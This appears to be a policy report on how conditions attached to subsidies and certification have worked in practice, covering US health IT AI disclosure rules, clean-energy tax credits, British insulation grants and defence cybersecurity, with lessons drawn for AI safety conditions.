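The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, extended it to AI in January 2024. Under the new rule, vendors of certified software had to disclose information about the predictive tools they supplied with it, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes", often called a model card, included who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what risks the developer knew about. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule set no minimum performance, so a vendor could sell a sepsis alert that performed poorly, as long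 as it disclosed the results.

By this time the incentive payments had ended, but the government still had leverage over vendors. Certification is voluntary, yet more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz, and they rely on it to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records. A vendor that gave up its certificate would have lost most of its market. The subsidy had helped create a certification system to which the government could add conditions years later without paying more grants.

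### The withdrawal of the AI rules

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and to drop the model cards. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that it was much less sweeping than the proposal. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it still withdrew the model card requirement and the duty to manage the tools' risks. Both formally remain in force until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

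Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal anti-discrimination rule.

The first reason is true, but clinicians were not the only readers. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some said the main audience was hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. This seems right, since a description of the training data is useful to a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts, even if it is no use to a nurse on a night shift.

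The argument about cost is harder to assess. ONC's parent department, HHS, estimated that the original proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in its first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average, which implies about 350 developers. Pennic reports that the final rule should save $108.1 million a year, or roughly $300,000 per developer. The AI duties account for only part of these savings, which cover all the rule's changes. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that lower barriers will bring more competition and give providers more choice. That is plausible for small vendors, but the AI duties had applied for less than two years, a short time in which to detect any effect on investment. The vendors' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of ONC's adjustments to certification, though it was still evaluating the rule.

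ONC's third reason leaves a gap, because many predictive tools in health records software fall outside the FDA's medical device review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the only federal rule left for those tools is the one against discrimination. A sepsis alert that missed a third of cases in every group of patients might well comply with that rule.

The withdrawal was slower and more open than the Pentagon's change of policy on AI contracts. ONC had to publish a proposal, accept comments for two months and explain its decision, and the process will have taken a year by the time the change takes effect. This gave hospitals time to prepare, even though ONC overrode most of the commenters.

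Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to request it again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can interpret the answers. The withdrawal is therefore likely to hurt the hospitals that were slowest to adopt electronic records.

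Medicare's own use of AI illustrates why it is worth recording how AI performs after installation. In a six-state pilot, private vendors use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84 percent. The reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of the demands only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the records.

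## US clean-energy tax credits with labour and sourcing conditions

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 put two kinds of conditions on clean-energy tax credits. The labour rules were a bonus condition. Developers of solar farms and other energy projects earned a much larger credit if they paid standard local wages and employed apprentices, and a smaller one if they didn't. The rules for electric cars were an entry condition. Buyers got no credit unless final assembly took place in North America, and the Act's battery rules took effect in April 2023. Solar developers and car buyers differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the type of condition.

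### The fivefold credit

A developer that met the labour rules received five times the base credit, according to *Frequently asked questions about the prevailing wage and apprenticeship* from the IRS, the US tax authority. The Hive Makes' *IRA Prevailing Wage and Apprenticeship Bonus Credits* gives the standard example, in which the credit rises from 6 percent of a project's cost to 30 percent.

To earn the higher rate, the developer had to pay every labourer and mechanic at least the prevailing wage, which the Department of Labor sets for each trade and area. Apprentices from registered programmes also had to work a minimum share of the construction hours, 10 percent for projects begun before 2023 and 15 percent for those begun in 2024 or later. A contractor with four or more workers on the project had to hire at least one apprentice. The developer was also responsible for its contractors'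 and subcontractors' compliance, and the IRS encouraged developers to write the rules into their contracts.

Solar projects begun in early 2022 qualified for a 26 percent credit with no labour rules, so a developer that refused the new terms would have lost most of the subsidy previously available. For large projects, the bonus therefore worked almost like a requirement for receiving the credit. Even if nearly all of them complied, that would be weak evidence that firms would accept such terms for a modest bonus.

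### One project in dollars

Suppose, using invented costs, that a developer builds a solar farm for $20 million with 40,000 hours of construction labour. The prevailing wage is $15 an hour more than the developer would otherwise pay.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Credit at 30 percent | $6,000,000 |
| Credit at 6 percent | $1,200,000 |
| Extra credit | $4,800,000 |
| Higher wages | $600,000 |
| Recruiting and supervising apprentices | $60,000 |
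| Checking payrolls and keeping records | $100,000 |
| Net gain from complying | $4,040,000 |

The developer would be better off with the base credit only if the wage difference reached $116 an hour. The government pays $4.8 million for labour practices that cost the developer $760,000. That is generous if the only aim is to secure those practices, but Congress also wanted the larger credit to get more clean energy built.

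A developer that breaks the rules can keep the higher rate by paying to correct the breach. It must pay each underpaid worker the missing wages, plus interest at 6 percentage points above a federal short-term rate, and pay the IRS $5,000 per worker. The penalty for missing apprentice hours is $50 an hour.

If a subcontractor underpaid 20 workers by $8 an hour for 500 hours each, the developer would owe them $80,000 plus about $8,000 in interest, and owe the IRS $100,000. If the project also fell 1,000 apprentice hours short, that would add $50,000. The total would be $238,000, about 5 percent of the $4.8 million extra credit. If the developer estimates a 10 percent chance of such a breach, its expected loss is $23,800. Without the right to correct the breach, it would lose the whole extra credit, and the expected loss would be $480,000.

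However, a developer might pay the penalty rather than comply. The IRS charges $500 per missing apprentice hour if it decides that the developer deliberately ignored the apprenticeship rules. This project needed only 6,000 apprentice hours, so ignoring them all would cost $3 million, which is less than the extra credit. A flat penalty per hour or per worker deters less as the subsidy grows.

The IRS also lists factors it may consider when judging whether a breach was deliberate, such as whether the developer reviewed wages every quarter and told workers how to report underpayment. A developer can therefore prepare for an audit, unlike many recipients of the pandemic loans. The IRS can demand payroll records, and workers can also report violations, since they know what they earned and have a reason to complain if they were underpaid. AI safety conditions would often lack a similar check, because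 an applicant rejected by a faulty system may never learn that it made a mistake.

### Small projects and scarce apprentices

Projects with an output of less than one megawatt received the higher rate without meeting the labour rules. For a $200,000 rooftop system, the difference between 6 and 30 percent is $48,000. If finding apprentices and documenting wages cost $50,000, the owner would be better off with the base credit. The exemption avoided this, but left workers on small projects without the scheme's labour protections. Congress also exempted projects whose construction began before 29 January 2023.

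Exempting small projects from wage conditions makes sense because they employ few people. A size exemption would suit AI less well, because a three-person company can use a system that screens thousands of tenants. An AI scheme could instead exempt uses that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

A good-faith exception covered developers who could not find apprentices. The developer had to send a written request to at least one suitable registered programme at least 45 days before the apprentices were due to start. If the programme did not answer within five business days, or refused for reasons other than the developer's failure to accept its standards, the developer was treated as having met the requirement for the apprentices it had requested. The exception lasted up to a year, after which the developer had to ask again.

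This kept a shortage of apprentices from holding up construction. An AI scheme could do the same if evaluators were fully booked, but it would then pay the higher rate for untested systems. It could require the firm to have the test done once an evaluator became available, whereas apprentices can't be added to a solar farm that is already built.

### Whether the labour rules slowed investment

There is little causal evidence on whether the labour rules slowed construction. The US solar industry installed nearly 50 gigawatts in 2024, about a fifth more than in 2023, so the rules did not stop it from growing. But the larger credit took effect with the rules, and demand for electricity was rising. Construction might have grown faster with the same credit and no labour rules.

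Researchers could use the exemptions to test whether developers found the rules costly enough to avoid. They could check whether developers built unusually many projects just below one megawatt, or rushed to start work just before 29 January 2023. Neither test would be conclusive, because other rules also depend on a project's size, and a developer can start work early without building anything extra.

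The dollar example suggests that the rules deterred few large projects, because the extra credit was worth several times the cost of complying. But it does not account for delay, and some lenders may have waited for clearer terms. The IRS and the Treasury published final regulations only in June 2024, almost two years after the Act, and left the rules for the main investment credits for later. A wage increase that was small compared with the credit could also have sunk a project with a thin profit margin, if its finances already depended on the full 30 percent.

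### Sourcing rules for electric cars

The car credit was worth up to $7,500, and the Act tightened its terms in stages. From August 2022, final assembly had to take place in North America. From January 2023, the credit excluded buyers with high incomes, cars priced above $55,000, and vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles priced above $80,000.

The battery rules took effect on 18 April 2023 and split the credit in half. A car earned $3,750 if at least 40 percent of its critical battery minerals came from the United States, a country with a US free-trade agreement, or recycling in North America. It earned the other $3,750 if at least 50 percent of its battery components came from North America. The required percentages rose in 2024 and would have continued to rise.

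About 24 models had qualified before the April change, according to BloombergNEF. The government's new list had 17, of which 14 were already on sale. Transport Topics' *Only 10 EVs Qualify for Full $7,500 US Tax Credit* reports that the number eligible for the full amount fell by roughly half. CarBuzz's *BMW, Genesis, And BMW Among 5 Manufacturers Who Lose Out Big Time* instead counts 11 models with the full credit, nine with half and six that lost it entirely. The totals probably differ partly because a model can come in several versions, and one version of Tesla's Model 3 qualified for twice as much as another.

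The Treasury argued that families would still have a number of options and that the rules would build up US production (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Critics replied that the rules worked against the goal of getting more people to drive electric cars. Reason's *The Inflation Reduction Act Is Screwing Up the Market for Electric Vehicles* (2023) argued that the rules meant it was not worthwhile for Volkswagen to sell a cheap new model in the United States, when the average new electric car cost nearly $67,000.

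Carmakers could do little to meet the battery rules at first, because switching battery suppliers takes years. General Motors cut the price of its newly ineligible models by $7,500 (Fortune, 2024). A company that can afford such a cut keeps its customers without meeting the condition.

### How leased cars escaped

Congress had also created a credit of up to $7,500 for commercial vehicles, with no rules on assembly, batteries or the buyer's income. In December 2022 the Treasury announced that leasing companies could claim it for cars they leased to individuals. A driver could therefore lease a Korean-built car that did not qualify for the purchase credit, and the leasing company could pass on the $7,500 through lower payments.

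Leasing doubled to 26 percent of electric-car acquisitions in 2023, according to Fortune. The best evidence on why comes from *The Effects of “Buy American”* (Allcott, Kane and colleagues, 2026), which combines monthly national registrations with prices from millions of dealership transactions in 2022 and 2023. The paper compares electric models with petrol cars before and after each change in eligibility. Among models that lost the purchase credit because of where they were assembled, the share leased rose by 40 to 45 percentage points relative to petrol cars. The paper attributes about 85 percent of the overall rise in leasing to the sourcing rules and the rest to the income limits.

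Some dealers suggested that customers lease a car and buy it soon afterwards, which would have turned almost any purchase into an eligible lease. Texas registration records suggest that few customers did this.

The same could happen with AI. If a government required a safety test for software a firm bought but not for software supplied as part of a consultant's service, suppliers would have a strong reason to sell the service instead. The condition should apply to the AI system whatever form the contract takes.

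### What the car credits achieved

Allcott and colleagues also built a model of the car market to estimate what would have happened under other policies. In it, buyers with different incomes switch between car models, between leasing and buying, and between electric and petrol cars when prices change, and carmakers set prices to maximise profits. The researchers fitted the model to their leasing results and to a survey of which other cars buyers had considered, then recalculated sales for summer 2023.

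Researchers compared the 2022 credits with having no credits and with keeping the previous credit. The previous credit phased out for each manufacturer after it had sold 200,000 electric cars, so Tesla and General Motors no longer received it and foreign companies got most of the benefit.

| Estimated effect of the 2022 credits | Compared with no credits | Compared with the earlier credit |
|---|---|---|
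| Additional electric cars per year | 260,000 | About a third as many |
| Additional cars per 100 credits paid | 28 | 16 |
| Taxpayer cost per additional car | $26,500 | $36,500 |
| Rise in the US-assembled share of electric cars | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Taxpayer cost per additional car-industry job | $563,000 | $169,000 |
| Benefits to the US per dollar spent | $1.11 | $1.96 |

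The cost per additional car is much higher than $7,500 because most recipients would have chosen an electric car anyway. If 28 of every 100 credits lead to an extra sale, the government pays about $26,800 per additional car at the full rate.

These figures describe the credits and their conditions together. In the model, removing the sourcing rules from purchases raised electric-car sales moderately, but the US-assembled share fell by 9 percentage points and the industry lost about 3,500 jobs. The rules thus shifted a noticeable share of sales towards US-made cars and somewhat reduced adoption, but had little effect on employment in an industry of about 850,000 workers.

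Exempting leases from the sourcing rules did little for electric-car adoption, since applying the rules to leases would have reduced sales only slightly. Many people who leased a foreign electric car to get the credit would otherwise have bought an American one, or bought the foreign one without a subsidy. The exemption returned between $0.45 and $1.11 in benefits to the US for each dollar it cost. The figure depends on the assumed damage from carbon emissions and on whether the government ended the exemption by tightening the rules for leases or loosening them for purchases.

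The model does not cover the slower changes that Congress most wanted, such as new battery factories and supply chains outside China. Few excluded vehicle models changed where they were assembled during the study. The researchers estimate that sustaining the additional US production would have required $2.4 billion to $4 billion of investment, roughly the cost of one or two large plants. Whether the credits benefited the United States overall also depends on the cost of raising taxes. If each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy $1.40, the country was worse off with the credits than it would have been without them.

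An AI safety condition could follow a similar pattern in its first year or two. If suppliers cannot get their products tested quickly, customers will switch to products that already have certificates, and few products will become safer. Suppliers would make their products safer later, if they expected the scheme to last long enough to justify the work.

### The dispute over overloaded subsidies

Governments often want a subsidy to serve several purposes at once. Ezra Klein criticised this in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, an April 2023 New York Times column. One of his main examples was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion to bring semiconductor manufacturing to the United States.

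The Department of Commerce required companies seeking more than $150 million in these grants to explain how they would give factory and construction workers access to affordable childcare. These companies also had to share some of their profits with the government if profits greatly exceeded their projections. Builders had to pay prevailing wages. Recipients could not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The department also asked about their plans for share buybacks and for including small and minority-owned suppliers.

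Klein argues that requirements can together make a project unattractive even if no single one would have stopped it. Each of these goals may be worthwhile, but chips already cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, and the grants were meant to close that gap. Every new requirement uses up some of the grant and gives officials another matter to negotiate.

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, replied that childcare served the main goal. The factories would need many more workers than the industry could find, she said, and parents could not take the jobs without childcare. This is a reasonable defence of the childcare rule, but not of a limit on buybacks. It also depends on the department knowing better than chipmakers how to recruit their staff.

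Another reply is that companies still applied for the money. Makers of the most advanced chips asked for more than $70 billion, when the department planned to spend about $28 billion on them. This is good evidence that the terms did not drive these firms away, but the terms may still have done harm, because a company can accept a costly condition and then build a smaller factory or ask for a larger grant.

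The evidence on delay is mixed. The department completed its first award in September 2024, 25 months after the Act became law, and most of the largest awards followed in November and December. Officials had to set up a new office and negotiate each award individually, so the social conditions explain only part of this time, and possibly very little. In October 2024 Congress exempted many of the projects from federal environmental review, which suggests that legislators thought this requirement, at least, caused delay. But when TSMC postponed its first Arizona factory in 2023, it blamed a shortage of skilled workers, which fits Raimondo's argument better than Klein's.

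Construction also went ahead while companies waited for their grants. The same Act gave chipmakers a 25 percent tax credit with no childcare or profit-sharing rules, and spending on new electronics factories rose severalfold between 2021 and 2024. Firms may have built because of the tax credit, or because they expected the grants to arrive eventually. The spending totals don't show how much faster they would have built if the grants had carried fewer conditions.

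Klein's argument is a good reason to limit the number of conditions on an AI subsidy. A safety test can serve the subsidy's main purpose, since a company gains little from software it has to withdraw after an accident. Adding rules on wages, domestic suppliers and training would make the test harder to accept, even if the test itself cost no more.

### How long the conditions lasted

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended the car credits after September 2025, seven years early. It also ended the exception for leased cars. Buyers rushed to use the credits before the deadline, and sales in October were 30 percent lower than a year before.

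To qualify for the credits, wind and solar developers had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or have their projects running by the end of 2027. The multiplier for meeting the labour rules remained, but projects that no longer qualify for any credit cannot benefit from it.

The Treasury and the IRS also made it harder for wind and large solar projects to prove that they had begun construction. A federal judge cancelled that change in June 2026. The judge found that the government had not properly considered how far developers relied on the earlier rules, or explained why it was changing them, according to Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations*. The decision came less than a month before the July deadline. Developers were already rushing to start work by then, according to Acharya (2026), *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*.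 Law360's *Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush* reports that investors later questioned whether some projects had done enough to qualify.

The 2025 law also added a sourcing condition. Developers and manufacturers can lose several of the remaining credits if they receive too much "material assistance" from companies under the control or jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The IRS (2026) explained in February how to calculate this assistance for clean-electricity projects begun after 2025 and for certain manufactured components.

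The test measures the share of costs that does not come from such companies, which Utility Dive reports must be at least 50 percent for solar components sold in 2026. If a manufacturer spends $100 on the relevant materials and $45 goes to a Chinese-controlled supplier, the share is 55 percent and the component passes. If $55 goes to that supplier, the share falls to 45 percent and the manufacturer loses the credit. A manufacturer just below the threshold cannot correct the shortfall for a fee, as a developer that underpays its workers can.

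The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) says the lack of guidance held back investment and complicated deals in the months after the law passed. The February notice gave firms interim methods they could rely on, but the government set no date for full regulations.

The United States has become less dependent on solar modules from several Southeast Asian countries, according to an analysis by the finance company Crux described in *US policy landscape has driven domestic manufacturing* (Casey, 2026). Tariffs and manufacturing subsidies changed over the same period, so the foreign-company rules explain at most part of this shift.

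The government has also changed conditions on grants it had already awarded. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paying partly with CHIPS money it had promised but not yet handed over. As part of the deal, it cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

Such changes matter most for conditions that take years to meet. A developer recovers the cost of higher wages when it claims the credit for a finished project, but a carmaker that built a battery plant to meet the sourcing rules may have expected to benefit until 2032. An AI supplier deciding whether to hire a permanent testing team faces a similar risk. Governments could reduce that risk by paying part of the testing cost up front or guaranteeing that a certificate will count for a fixed number of years, even if they later close the scheme to new applicants.

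## British home-insulation grants that required certified installers

In 2020, English builders had to pay for certification to work on a subsidy scheme that the government planned to close after six months. Too few became certified, and the scheme improved only about 7 percent of the homes it aimed to reach. Later British schemes had enough certified installers to treat hundreds of thousands of homes, but almost all the external wall insulation fitted under these schemes before mid-January 2025 had major defects.

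### The voucher and its results

The UK government opened the Green Homes Grant voucher scheme on 30 September 2020 with a budget of £1.5 billion. It offered homeowners in England up to two-thirds of the cost of insulation or low-carbon heating, capped at £5,000, or £10,000 for low-income households. Ministers wanted to create jobs quickly during the pandemic and cut carbon emissions.

A homeowner had to get a quote from an eligible installer before applying for a voucher, and the installer collected the money after finishing the work. Installers had to register with TrustMark, a non-profit company that runs the government-endorsed quality scheme, and hold a certificate for the relevant technical standard, which for insulation was PAS 2030. The government hoped these conditions would ensure good work and keep out rogue traders.

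The UK's public spending watchdog compared the plan with the likely outcome in the National Audit Office's *Green Homes Grant Voucher Scheme* (2021).

| | Plan | Outcome expected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes improved | 600,000 | 47,500 |
| Total spending | £1.5 billion | £314 million |
| Spending on vouchers | Most of the budget | £256 million |
| Programme management and administration | Low fixed costs | £50.5 million |
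| Jobs supported | Up to 82,500 over six months | Up to 5,600 over a year |

Administration accounted for 16 percent of spending, or more than £1,000 per home. The final number of homes was lower still, at 43,168, according to the *Evaluation of the Green Homes Grant Voucher Scheme (GHGVS)* (2023), which the research company Ipsos carried out for the government.

The target was unrealistic however many installers joined. The vouchers paid about £5,400 per home, but the budget allowed only £2,500. At that rate, £1.5 billion would have covered fewer than 280,000 homes.

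### Why so few installers joined

On launch day, 880 potential installers were registered with TrustMark. By 6 November, only 248 of them had joined the scheme. The number of active installers reached 1,008 by August 2021, four months after the scheme closed to new applicants. Another 867 firms had applied to join but failed or cancelled. In March 2021, seven types of home improvement each had more than 100 live applications for every registered installer.

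Certification took money and time. Ipsos' *Evaluation of the Green Homes Grant Voucher Scheme (GHGV)* (2022) surveyed 218 participating installers, most of them firms with fewer than ten employees. About 61 percent had gained at least one registration or certificate to take part. Those that reported their training costs had spent £5,026 on average. A firm making £500 profit per job would need about ten extra jobs to recover that cost.

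A firm also needs time to do those jobs. Joining the scheme took about a month on average and up to five months in some cases. A firm that began the joining process on launch day would typically have finished around the end of October. Customers who applied in November then waited an average of 113 days for a voucher, so the firm could expect to start its first jobs in late February or March. The government had planned to end the scheme on 31 March.

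In mid-November the government extended the scheme by a year, which should have made certification more attractive. But in February it cut that year's funding to £320 million, and on 27 March it gave four days' notice that it would stop taking applications, so any installer that had doubted the scheme would last was right to be cautious.

The business department first proposed a two-year scheme, but the Treasury rejected this because it wanted to create jobs quickly. Officials then had 12 weeks to design and launch the scheme, and consulted installers only after ministers had announced it. They set aside £7.5 million for training, but the courses ran from early 2021 to September 2021, too late for many trainees to benefit from the vouchers.

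The requirement encouraged firms that joined the scheme to get certified. Of those that gained a registration or certificate, 86 percent said the scheme had prompted them to, and only 8 percent had been planning to anyway. TrustMark registration among the surveyed firms rose from 43 percent to 99 percent. But Ipsos surveyed only firms that joined, so its results can't show how many others the requirement put off. The evidence on those firms comes from trade bodies. One surveyed 102 installers and reported frustration with the cost and paperwork of accreditation, while others said the six-month timescale had deterred their members from investing in training.

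### How much certification explains

Households applied for vouchers for 113,736 homes. About 46 percent of these applications were rejected or withdrawn, 16 percent ended with an expired voucher, and 38 percent led to completed work. The scheme improved 43,168 of the 600,000 homes planned, and homes for which no one applied made up 87 percent of the shortfall.

A shortage of installers would do most damage at this stage, because nobody could apply without a quote. But some homeowners never looked for an installer. Those who decided against applying told Ipsos that they worried about their share of the cost, the disruption and how long the work would take to pay for itself. The number of missing applications is therefore an upper limit on how many the installer shortage prevented at this stage, and is probably far above the true figure.

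Poor processing made the shortage worse. The government signed a contract with its administrator, ICF, 12 days before launch, and the full digital application system was never ready. Staff had to check many applications by hand, and ICF said the department's requirements were complex and unclear and kept changing. Homeowners who applied in October waited an average of 137 days for a voucher. In mid-2021, 80 percent of installers that had completed a job were still owed money for at least one voucher, and some had put voucher work aside in favour of private customers. Late payment raised the cost of taking part even for firms that were already certified.

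The pandemic seems to have mattered less. Applications fell to their lowest monthly level in January 2021, when restrictions on movement returned, but the scheme was also getting bad press by then. Ipsos found that Covid-19 had little effect on whether households and firms were willing or able to take part, although it disrupted in-person training.

In a parallel scheme, the government gave local authorities £500 million to improve homes, and TrustMark also audited the installations. The first two phases delivered £302 million of work in 39,000 homes by September 2022, or about 60 percent of the budget, compared with 17 percent for the vouchers. This suggests that a certification requirement need not prevent a scheme from delivering much of its work, but the two schemes differed in too many other ways to measure the requirement's effect. The local authorities had about two years to deliver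 the work, officials had been planning the scheme since 2019, and households did not have to find an installer and apply for a voucher themselves.

Most plausibly, certification reduced uptake mainly because the scheme was so short. A £5,000 cost that would have been tolerable over several years of work was hard to justify for a few months, especially once installers heard that payments were late. Estimating the separate effects of certification and scheme length would require comparing the scheme with a similar short one that had no certification rule, or with a longer one that did.

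### Defects in almost every external wall

The UK also subsidises insulation through the Energy Company Obligation, which requires energy suppliers to pay for improvements, mostly in low-income homes. Suppliers recover the cost through customers' bills. The government decides how much suppliers must achieve and who is eligible, though the money never passes through the Treasury. The fourth version, ECO4, began in April 2022, and the smaller Great British Insulation Scheme followed in 2023. Both required installers to be registered with TrustMark.

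Supply was much less of a problem under ECO4, where yearly installations rose from about 88,500 in the first year to 309,000 in the third. This suggests that certified capacity can grow when firms expect the work to continue.

The quality was dreadful. In the summer of 2025, auditors inspected a random sample of 758 homes with wall insulation fitted under the two schemes before 16 January that year. The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) gives the results:

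| | External wall insulation | Internal wall insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with major defects | 98 percent | 29 percent |
| Of all homes, those with an immediate health or safety risk | 6 percent | 2 percent |
| Estimated number with major defects | 22,000 to 23,000 | 9,000 to 13,000 |

In a typical defect, the installer had not extended the roof edge over the thicker wall, so rain could get behind the insulation. Some homes had exposed live cables, and some had too little ventilation for a gas boiler, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. TrustMark expected repairs to most external walls to cost £5,000 to £18,000 if done before serious damage occurred. In the worst case it had seen, damp and rot had raised the repair cost above £250,000.

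More than a third of the households that the auditors reached refused to let them in, and people with visible damp may have been keener to accept, so the audit may overstate how common defects were. But even if households with external wall insulation refused at the same rate, and all those that refused had perfect insulation, over 60 percent of external wall jobs would still have had major defects.

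### How the checks missed them

Several organisations were supposed to protect households from bad installers. UKAS, the national accreditation body, checked the eight certification bodies. Those bodies certified installers and inspected some of their jobs against PAS 2030, the standard for individual improvements. TrustMark inspected other jobs against PAS 2035, which covers the effect on the whole house. A "retrofit coordinator" oversaw each project.

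The coordinator was the only one of these with a role in every job, but often worked for the installer or depended on it for business. Coordinators did not have to visit the site until the government had the standard revised in 2025. They could lose a client if they rejected bad work, and ran little risk if they approved it from photographs.

Certification bodies had to inspect only 3 to 7 percent of each installer's external wall jobs, with the rate depending on earlier results. Installers could stay near the bottom of this range by switching to another certification body or using several at once, so that no single body built up much of a record on them. UKAS also found that the certification bodies had records of fewer jobs than TrustMark did, possibly because installers had under-reported their work.

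At these inspection rates, installers could profit from cutting corners. Suppose an installer has to spend £18,000 to repair a bad job, but only if an inspector finds it. With a 3 percent chance of inspection, the expected cost is £540, so any shortcut that saves more than that is profitable. With a 20 percent chance, the expected cost rises to £3,600. The risk of losing the certificate should add to this, but the government did not press for mass suspensions until the end of 2024.

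TrustMark held the records that could have revealed the pattern, but its analytical systems were not fully working until the second half of 2024, three years after it took over the monitoring from the energy regulator, Ofgem. Its funding came mainly from a £45 fee for each installation, and it said it could not afford to hire enough auditors or develop its data analysis sooner. The data was also hard to analyse because TrustMark received more than 30 forms for each project.

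The way auditors scored installations also hid serious faults. In 2023 Ipsos judged the voucher scheme's quality checks effective, partly because installations passed 84 percent of the questions in TrustMark's audits. External wall insulation passed 79 percent. But an average audit had about 18 questions, so a typical external wall job could have failed nearly four, and one failure can be enough to let in water. Auditors interviewed for the evaluation had seen poor ventilation and roof lines that installers had not extended, which they described as relatively frequent but "not hugely problematic". Auditors did not agree on common categories for the severity of defects until March 2025.

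None of the other parties had much reason to check the work more closely. Households usually could not judge its quality, and one told Ofgem that the installer had dismissed a complaint because the insulation was free. The energy suppliers paid for the jobs but only had to check that the installer was registered. In November 2022, officials had listed the risk that TrustMark might not check work properly, but they rated it "very unlikely" and did not pursue it. The National Audit Office found nobody who could fully explain how the system was supposed to work.

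### The same certificates with a different customer

Certified installers did much better under two other schemes, which gave grants to local authorities and social landlords and used the same TrustMark system. The government audited these schemes and found major defects in about 12 percent of the external wall insulation, compared with 98 percent under the supplier-funded schemes. The sample was fairly small, at 188 external and internal wall installations, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The houses and firms may also have differed between the schemes.

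The most likely explanation is that someone other than the installer was checking the work. A housing association owns the building and will have to deal with any damp, so it has good reason to inspect the work. The government had also appointed an agent to oversee at least some of the grant-funded schemes, but not ECO4. Rosenow, Boardman and Archer-Brown (2025), three energy researchers, blame a deeper failure of governance, saying the government left a complex task to the market. The comparison partly supports them, since private firms also did the work under the grant-funded schemes, but their customer was a public body or landlord.

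### Repairs and reforms

TrustMark warned the government about external wall insulation in October 2024. By the end of January 2025, certification bodies had suspended 38 installers, and Ofgem then wrote to about 60,000 households. The government asked the certification bodies to inspect 20 percent of external wall jobs under ECO4. TrustMark gave them access to its records, which makes under-reporting easier to spot. Officials also agreed that an installer should no longer hold certificates from several bodies for the same type of work, but in autumn 2025 they were still deciding how to enforce this.

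By mid-September 2025, installers had fully repaired only 2,934 homes, less than a tenth of those the government believed to have major defects, and there was no timetable for the rest. The original installer has to pay for repairs. If it has gone out of business, a guarantee should cover up to £20,000, but officials did not have full details of the guarantees. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies to avoid paying and then register new ones. Certification bodies had reinstated 21 of the 38 suspended installers after those installers repaired the faults found in the first rounds of audits.

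### When certification restricts supply and when it fails to protect quality

Certification restricts supply when few firms are certified at launch and each firm must pay a fixed cost to qualify before it earns anything. Small firms have fewer jobs from which to recover that cost, especially if the scheme is short. A shortage of assessors can also restrict supply, as US defence contractors have found with cybersecurity certification. A government can avoid much of this by announcing the requirement well before funding starts, paying for training early and committing to several years of funding.

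Certification fails to protect quality when it mainly shows that a firm can do good work, and nobody independent checks enough of the work it goes on to do. The risk is greatest when customers cannot recognise a bad job and the checker depends on the firm for income or information. Making certification harder to get would do little to fix this and would exclude more firms.

An AI subsidy could run into the same shortage of approved products. As with health records software, a product that passed its test could also become unsafe when the buyer sets it up. The grant agency could pay evaluators directly to test a random sample of installed systems and count those with a dangerous fault, instead of averaging scores across a checklist. The agency would also need its own list of installations, because suppliers could otherwise keep some out of the sample by not reporting them.

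## Cybersecurity conditions in US defence contracts

The US Department of Defense first let contractors assess their own cybersecurity, then built a system of outside assessors to check them. In July 2026 it suspended the outside checks, four months before they were due to become widespread. The security standard barely changed over this period, so the case is mostly about what happens when a buyer changes how firms must prove they meet a condition.

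### The standard and the 72-hour duty

The condition protects "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts even though it is not secret, such as engineering drawings for a missile part. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold it for the Pentagon have had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, they must ask for a second proof of identity at login, keep records of who opened which files, and end access for employees who leave. Contractors that hold only basic contract information must meet 15 simpler requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

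The contract clause that imposes the 110 requirements also gives contractors an ongoing duty to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them. GSA's AI clause allows the same period for reporting violations. Contractors must also preserve images of the affected computers for 90 days so that investigators can examine them.

Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, officials must not treat a contractor's report of a cyber incident, by itself, as evidence that its security was inadequate. Without that protection, a firm might search less thoroughly for intruders. After the Anthropic dispute, AI suppliers would probably want similar protection.

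The clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the protected information, and they report incidents directly to the Pentagon. Outside assessment was meant to extend to subcontractors too. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that if the main contract required an outside assessment, a subcontractor holding the same kind of information would need its own.

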